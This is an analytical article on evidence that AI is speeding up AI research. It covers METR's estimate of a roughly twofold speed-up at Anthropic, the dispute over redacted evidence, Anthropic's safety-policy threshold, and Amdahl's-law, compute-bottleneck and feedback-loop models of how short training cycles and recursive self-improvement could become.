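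Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity are much higher than METR's estimate for the company. In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. A few months earlier, they had given about half that figure for Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company equally. For example, a researcher who sets up ten experiments in an afternoon still has to wait for the GPUs to run them, and all ten may fail.

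METR had other reasons to distrust such answers. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of past studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

METR heard that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people. It cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, although researchers described early signs of it doing so in several parts of the process.

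The strongest alternative explanation, from the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, is that Anthropic may have gained the same benefit from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, but a year later. The best scores across the industry began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Developers train these models with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Most of that acceleration came from OpenAI, and Anthropic's scores did not speed up similarly until late 2025.

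Epoch AI's analysis provides some support for this. It found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of the four measures it examined. A separate trend for reasoning models, with a one-off jump and growth two to three times as fast, fit the data best. Nostalgebraist adds that nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

This also weakens the argument based on how long the speed-up has lasted. OpenAI's models kept improving at the faster rate after 2024, so a change of training method can apparently raise the pace for a long time. METR saw figures on reinforcement learning at Anthropic that might settle the question, but it could not publish them.

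### How much Anthropic redacted

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version. METR writes that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. The public version leaves out estimates of progress in algorithms, important intermediate measurements, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose where they depended on hidden evidence.

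Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that a full explanation of the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks METR is worried about.

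The argument is reasonable for details of training methods. It is less convincing for the evidence on how much of the speed-up comes from AI, because governments and the public need that evidence to judge how urgent the matter is. McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions, but his agreement is no substitute for the data. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

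Even publishing all the evidence might not have produced agreement. METR writes that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine them. For example, METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But it is not confident in this finding, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

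### Mythos, rival models and easily graded tasks

The philosopher Toby Ord objects that a single model, Mythos, distorts the trend. It came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for this, he finds that Anthropic's progress has sped up to only about 1.4 times the old rate.

For example, suppose the index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 21, which is 1.4 times as fast. If the size of Mythos added another 8 points in one year, the index would rise by 29 points that year. Someone who compared only the scores at the start and end of the year would conclude that progress was 1.9 times as fast, but the extra 8 points would not recur.

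Benjamin Todd raised a similar possibility in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, when Mythos was still the newest data point. He noted that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large. Anthropic could not keep increasing model size at that rate.

Models 2, 3 and 4, which came after Mythos, made a lasting change in the trend more plausible, according to Brinsa. If Mythos had brought only a jump, their scores should have risen at the old rate from a higher starting point. The results do not rule out a jump and a lasting change together. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data quite well.

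Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR did not base its conclusion mainly on the scores, which are just the part of its evidence that Anthropic did not redact. Rodriguez adds that the redacted evidence led METR to give more weight to the figure of two. This is a fair defence of METR's judgement, but it does not answer Ord's reading of the graph, and nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check the redacted evidence.

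The speed-up again fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the improvement since then, or that Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' models are. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to disprove METR's result with public data and ended up convinced by it.

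METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would have the same effect. If a more typical rate for that period was 20 points a year instead of 15, the current rate of 29 would be a speed-up of only about 1.45 times. Anthropic would still be improving just as fast today, but there would be a smaller increase to attribute to AI.

The index also covers only tasks that a program or another model can grade. This leaves out much of what researchers do, such as deciding which question to pursue. Naam's figures for OpenAI suggest slower progress on real research tasks than on tests, but he could not repeat the calculation for Anthropic because Anthropic has not published comparable data.

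METR replies that the index can also understate progress. Its mathematics scores have hardly accelerated, yet AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Benchmarks also become worse measures of the newest models' progress as scores approach the maximum. The estimate of a twofold speedup is therefore reasonable for well-specified tasks, but the evidence does not show whether progress on less clearly specified work has sped up by more or less than that.

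### Anthropic's own measures of automation

Anthropic also tracks how much of its research Claude does. In September 2026, it reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Claude "leads" a piece of work when it does it from start to finish while people supervise. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure also depends on their judgement.

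The index measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and the other 74 per cent took as long as before, the work as a whole would go 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Most of a doubling in speed would therefore have to come from Claude's help with work that people still lead, which is consistent with what Anthropic's staff told METR.

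An older measure gives much larger numbers. Anthropic asks each model to speed up code that trains a small language model. Anthropic reports that Claude made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

A gain like this affects only the part of the work where the faster code runs. If that part takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the overall speed-up is

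1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 20 per cent of the work (p) runs 52 times as fast (s), the work as a whole runs 1.24 times as fast. Even infinitely fast code would raise that only to 1.25, because the other 80 per cent would take as long as before. At LinkedIn, where a full training job takes about 33 minutes of a 2.4-day cycle, making the training code 52 times as fast would shorten the cycle by about 1 per cent.

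Training takes up far more of the cycle for a frontier model, but the training code has much less room for improvement. Code can become 52 times as fast only if it started out very inefficient, and engineers have usually tuned the code for a large run already. Upstage's engineers made theirs 1.8 times as fast for Solar Open, and Karpathy's agent cut the training time of his tuned project by 11 per cent in its first set of changes.

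Counting lines of code raises a similar problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of a researcher's job. He still concludes that coding agents more than doubled what each researcher achieved, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his modelling.

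### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains that before reaching that point, the company plans to take specific steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its own AI development. Whether the speed-up is 1.9 or 2 times therefore has practical consequences.

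In an earlier review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a negative one. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before fully automating it.

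Anthropic has described its speed-up differently from one document to the next:

| Date in 2026 | Where the estimate appeared | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Less than 2 |
| August | Private version of the same report | Just below 2, and plausibly above it |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| By early November | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
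| After METR's report | Stock-market filing, according to Rodriguez | Threshold crossed |

The September figure is a minimum, so it does not conflict with the higher August figure. The Haiku figure is lower than METR's 1.9 because METR also included the newest unreleased models.

The two August versions are harder to reconcile. Anthropic told the public plainly that the speed-up had not reached 2, but Brinsa reports that the private version contained the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

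METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but calls it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the new assessment, writing that the models seemed to have already crossed it.

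METR's estimated speed-up of about two meets the threshold for Anthropic if the total pace counts. If only the effect of AI counts, as Rodriguez's description suggests, METR's best guesses fall slightly short. Other causes would have raised the pace to 1.2 times the old rate, and AI would then have multiplied it by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. Both guesses are uncertain enough that the true figure could be on either side of the threshold.

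Anthropic announced plans on 26 October to list on the stock market, according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. Claiming rapid acceleration may therefore appeal to investors, but crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to expensive security measures.

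Rodriguez reports that Anthropic acknowledges crossing the threshold in a later version of the filing. In her paraphrase, Anthropic bases this on both the current pace of progress and what it expects from its next models. Those models could take the company past the threshold even if the present speed-up is slightly below 2. Anthropic had not announced a response and wrote only that it was evaluating the implications.

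## How short a full training cycle could become

METR's twofold estimate for Anthropic doesn't show how long each model takes to build, because a company can work on several at once. If every model took a year and a company started one each month, it would release twelve a year, but lessons from a finished model would take another year to reach users. The length of a single cycle therefore matters for recursive self-improvement, where each improved system has to exist before it can help build the next.

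That length is a sum:

total time = design + provisioning + training + evaluation + approval

Design includes preparing data and running small experiments, and provisioning means obtaining machines and getting them to work. Amdahl's law, the formula used earlier for faster training code, also gives the speed-up of the whole cycle when one stage gets faster. It is 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s), where p is the stage's share of the total time and s is its speed-up. If several stages get faster, the denominator is the sum of each stage's share divided by its own speed-up, which is 1 for unchanged stages.

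### A new model and a small update

The table compares a new model pretrained from scratch with a small update to an existing one. It supposes that agents do the design and evaluation ten times as fast as people, while the other stages take as long as before. All the durations are assumptions:

| Stage | New model, people (days) | New model, agents (days) | Update, people (hours) | Update, agents (hours) |
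|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 150 | 15 | 40 | 4 |
| Provisioning | 30 | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| Training | 120 | 120 | 7 | 7 |
| Evaluation | 45 | 4.5 | 24 | 2.4 |
| Approval | 15 | 15 | 48 | 48 |
| Total | 360 | 184.5 | 120 | 62.4 |

Two of the figures for the new model have some basis in practice. Tom Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) puts the training of a leading model at about three months, and the example adds a month for post-training. The thirty days for provisioning is close to what the Munich cluster needed. The update uses rented machines that are already running, and its approval time allows for a reviewer who has other work.

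Agents nearly double the speed of both cycles, but a different stage then limits each one. For the new model, training takes 65 per cent of the remaining time, so the developer would next have to shorten the training run. For the update, waiting for approval takes 77 per cent. Training ten times as fast would cut the update only from 62 hours to 56, while removing the wait would cut it to about 14.

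In practice, stages can overlap, which makes the cycle shorter than the sum of its stages. Developers can test early checkpoints while a run continues, and Davidson notes that they can keep improving their software while a model trains. Unplanned delays lengthen the cycle, and the proportional effect is largest for short cycles. An 11-day pause, like OpenAI's in September 2026, would lengthen the new model's original cycle by 3 per cent but make the five-day update take more than three times as long.

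### What one faster operation did for Gemini

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent in which two Gemini models propose changes to code, automatic tests score the results, and a database stores the programs so that the agent can build on the best ones. The agent found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in Gemini's training. The result is a measured example of Amdahl's law, because the operation became 23 per cent faster but Gemini's training time fell by only 1 per cent.

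These two numbers show roughly how much of the training time the operation had taken. At 1.23 times its old speed, it needs 18.7 per cent less time. If that saves 1 per cent of the total, its share was

0.01 / 0.187 = 0.053

or about 5 per cent. Even an operation that took no time at all would therefore have shortened training by only 5 per cent. In a 90-day run, the actual gain is about 22 hours.

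The effect on engineers' work was larger. According to Google DeepMind, tuning an operation like this used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports cutting similar work from weeks to hours, with code that runs 1.5 to 2 times as fast on production workloads. Both companies are describing their own systems. The time saved shortens a training cycle only if the run would otherwise have waited for the new code.

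AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. This speeds up a training run only if Google gives that run the extra machines. Google DeepMind says in a follow-up, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), that it has since deployed the agent's algorithms across critical parts of its infrastructure.

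### Whether retraining would block acceleration

If training is the longest remaining stage, it could slow down AI systems that would otherwise improve themselves quickly. In what he presents as a rough research note, Davidson examines this objection to the idea of a "software intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems do all AI research and software progress accelerates without additional chips.

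Davidson counts software progress in doublings, each of which halves the computing power needed to train an equally capable model. Ideas get harder to find, so the pace of progress does not double every time. His best guess is that software would have to double about five times before the pace doubled, if new software could improve the AI systems without retraining them. The true number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

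With retraining, the developer also has to halve the length of the training run to double the pace. One more doubling is enough if the developer uses it to train with half the computing power instead of to build a better model. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. In an extreme scenario where one doubling would have been enough, retraining makes two necessary, and acceleration takes twice as long. Retraining therefore slows acceleration without stopping it, and the effect is largest in the most extreme scenarios.

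Training runs would shorten slowly under this rule. A 100-day run would take 50 days after six doublings in efficiency and 25 days after twelve. Shortening it to one day would require about 40 doublings, or a trillionfold gain. A developer could instead use seven doublings for speed alone and retrain in less than a day, but the new model would be no better than the old one.

One of the argument's two assumptions about shorter runs is that developers can spread the training over enough processors, even though each step needs the weights from the step before. With steps of about 20 seconds, as in Meta's test on 98,000 GPUs, a 100-day run has 432,000 steps. Fitting them into one day would leave 0.2 seconds for each, including the exchange of gradients. A developer who couldn't reach that speed would need a method that trains the model as well in far fewer steps.

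The other assumption is that better algorithms help smaller runs as much as larger ones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite evidence against this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. By one estimate, pretraining efficiency has grown 2.5-fold a year for the largest runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If that is right, a developer who used better algorithms to shrink a run would lose part of the algorithms' benefit. This gap may exist only because developers have been looking for methods that work on ever larger clusters. With a fixed amount of computing power, they might find different methods.

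Davidson also simulated the process starting from the day AI takes over all research, when software is already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. The table shows how many months pass before capabilities become infinite in the simulation, though real systems would reach some limit first.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run 30 days | Retraining, first run 100 days |
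|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining causes a delay of much more than 20 per cent here because the simulation starts with long training runs and very fast research. In the simpler calculation, developers have already been shortening their runs as research sped up. Which is more realistic depends on whether full automation arrives suddenly or gradually.

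The simulation also generously assumes that half the computing power goes to further training of the current model and that all earlier training keeps its value. This amounts to continual training without catastrophic forgetting. Training on monthly web crawls in *TiC-LM* came fairly close to this with replay, but training on O'Neill's sequences of single facts did not. If each generation had to start from random weights, the delay would probably be longer. But Davidson leaves out improvements that need no new pretraining, such as better post-training and tools, and these could make progress faster.

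### Can more research labour replace experiments?

Agents can write an experiment in minutes, but a cluster still has to run it. Experiments use most of developers' research computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research and development computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

This could greatly reduce the gain in the new-model example. If 100 of the 150 design days are spent waiting for experiments and 50 on people's work, agents that work ten times as fast shorten the design stage to 105 days instead of 15. The whole cycle then takes 274.5 days and is only 1.3 times as fast as before.

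However, better thinking might reduce the number of experiments needed, because researchers with more time can choose them more carefully or use small runs to predict the results of large ones. The dispute is about how far this can go. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If computing becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages and a company responds by using 2 per cent more of it per researcher, σ is 2. If σ is above 1, one input can largely replace the other, and if it is below 1, each is of little use without the other.

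Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for research effort:

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is computing power for research, L is research labour, and γ is the weight given to computing. Suppose γ is 0.5 and both inputs start at 1, so that F is also 1. Agents then multiply the labour by 100, while the computing power stays the same:

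- If σ is 2, F = (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30.
- If σ is 0.5, F = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01), or about 1.98.

With the lower value, even unlimited labour could only double the research effort. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that if experiments and insight complement each other in this way, software-driven acceleration will last only until computing power runs short. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of this complementarity for AI research, but noted that many other parts of the economy show some.

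Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each company's computing power per employee with the price of computing relative to wages, and got a σ of 2.58. When they instead measured computing power by the number of experiments it could support at nearly the size of the company's largest model, they got −0.10. Their formula doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

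The estimates conflict because calculations became much cheaper, while models grew so quickly that an experiment at nearly full size became more expensive, even relative to wages. Companies also shifted their spending from wages towards computing. Judged by the price of a calculation, they seem to have replaced an expensive input with a cheap one, but judged by the price of a large experiment, they seem to have spent more because they could not do without experiments. The right estimate therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models. Karpathy's improvements carried over from 12 layers to 24, but Microsoft's engineers found a design error that had not shown up in smaller models.

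The data can't settle the matter because they contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This is very different from the estimate that experiments took 90 per cent, though the sources may define research differently. An error in the ratio would affect the result only if the true ratio changed over the years. The second estimate is especially sensitive to such changes because it in effect assumes that the number of possible full-size experiments never changed.

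Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could test this directly by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### How strong the feedback loop is

Cunningham and colleagues are economists and researchers at METR and several universities. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if developers stopped adding people and computing power. In their model, research makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems add to the research effort. The strength of this loop is the product of three numbers:

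loop strength = (algorithmic progress ÷ growth of research effort) × (gain in effort per gain in capability) × (gain in capability per gain in efficiency)

Progress accelerates by itself only if the product is greater than 1. The paper sets the first number at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research resources have both roughly tripled every year. On that assumption, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep the pace constant.

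They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Past models imply a value of 6.5 for the third number, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. Those 4.5 points must therefore double the research effort, or raise it by roughly 15 per cent per point.

There is little direct evidence of how much each point adds to engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not yet shown that AI made engineers faster. Staff at Anthropic later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, compounded, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough".

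They think that four is very likely an overestimate. Research also depends on computing power, so a researcher who becomes four times as productive does not multiply the total research effort by four. The following table shows what smaller gains would imply in the same calculation. The first two rows use the range of 1.4 to 2 that Cunningham and colleagues cite from METR's survey of technical workers:

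| Gain over 16 points | Extra effort per point | Loop strength | Increase needed to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 | 7.3 times |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 3.6 times |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 1.8 times |

A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. If companies keep adding people and computing power at the usual rate, a loop with a constant strength of 0.56 eventually makes algorithms improve about 2.3 times as fast as they would without it, since 1 / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3. With a strength of 0.28, they improve about 1.4 times as fast. METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled is therefore compatible with a loop that cannot yet sustain itself.

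The loop also appears to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows how much OpenAI now relies on agents, but it doesn't measure how much research they produce.

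A loop that passes the threshold might not stay above it. If training needs two processes and AI speeds up only one of them, the other soon takes up nearly all the remaining computation, as in Amdahl's law. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. In a single run of METR's test on the NanoGPT competition, an agent found cheap improvements at first, but its progress nearly stopped after it had spent a few thousand dollars. Human contributors' work was estimated to cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up, and its returns fell off much more slowly.

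Revenue from better models could support the loop by paying for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to act more slowly than improvements in software, and local opposition to data centres could slow it further. At least 20 American projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

### The cost of checking improvements

An agent that proposes changes faster also creates more changes to test. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measures how many tokens agents use to create and test updates to themselves, on top of the tokens they use for their tasks. These extra tokens are the "tax". The agents improve themselves without changing any weights, by revising their notes, their stored skills or the software that controls how they work.

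The researchers tried six methods for improving an agent, using two language models and 194 programming and command-line tasks. Three of the methods tested possible changes by running the agent again on earlier tasks. All three used more tokens on improving the agent than on doing the tasks, and testing accounted for between 74.8 and 93.6 per cent of the tokens used on improvement. If the agent could propose changes without using any tokens, that total would therefore fall by only 6 to 25 per cent.

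For comparison, Zhang and colleagues built a much simpler method. After every four tasks, the agent looks at its recent failures and rewrites a note of at most 2,048 tokens, without testing whether the new note helps. These are the results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the 89 command-line tasks:

| Method | Tasks solved (%) | Tokens used (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 69.7 | 186 |
| Simple note | 78.7 | 215 |
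| Meta-Harness (rewrites the control software) | 77.5 | 763 |
| EvoSkill (searches for reusable skills) | 71.9 | 899 |
| RRSI (rewrites the control software with limits on each change) | 74.2 | 606 |

Across both models and both sets of tasks, the note did at least as well as the three token-heavy methods and used 65.6 to 71.0 per cent fewer tokens on average. Its lead in accuracy is weak evidence that it works better, since it beat Meta-Harness by only one task in the table and the researchers tested only one order of tasks. The difference in token use is much larger, but the saving in money may be proportionally smaller, because nearly all the extra tokens that Meta-Harness and EvoSkill used were input, which providers usually charge less for than output.

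Some of the testing may be avoidable. On the same set of tasks, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest programs it had already kept, compared with 182 million for the tasks themselves. ELITE, a coding agent described by 虎嗅网, reads the code of several modified versions and combines their useful parts without comparing their scores on tasks. It reached 85.6 per cent on a software engineering test. Two rivals that do compare scores reached 86.7 and 88.3 per cent, but took about 8.8 and 3.2 times as long to improve. ELITE still checks that its code runs, and its developers needed a separate test to find out whether it had improved.

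Checking will probably take longer when the weights change, because the developer has to train each candidate first, as with SEAL, and should also retest old abilities. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) names independent validation as one of the field's central constraints, and finds that existing studies do not establish that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

People also still help check code at companies where AI writes most of it. 虎嗅网 reports that AI writes more than 75 per cent of production code at Google, but that only 11.9 per cent of proposed code changes there go through with very little human interaction.
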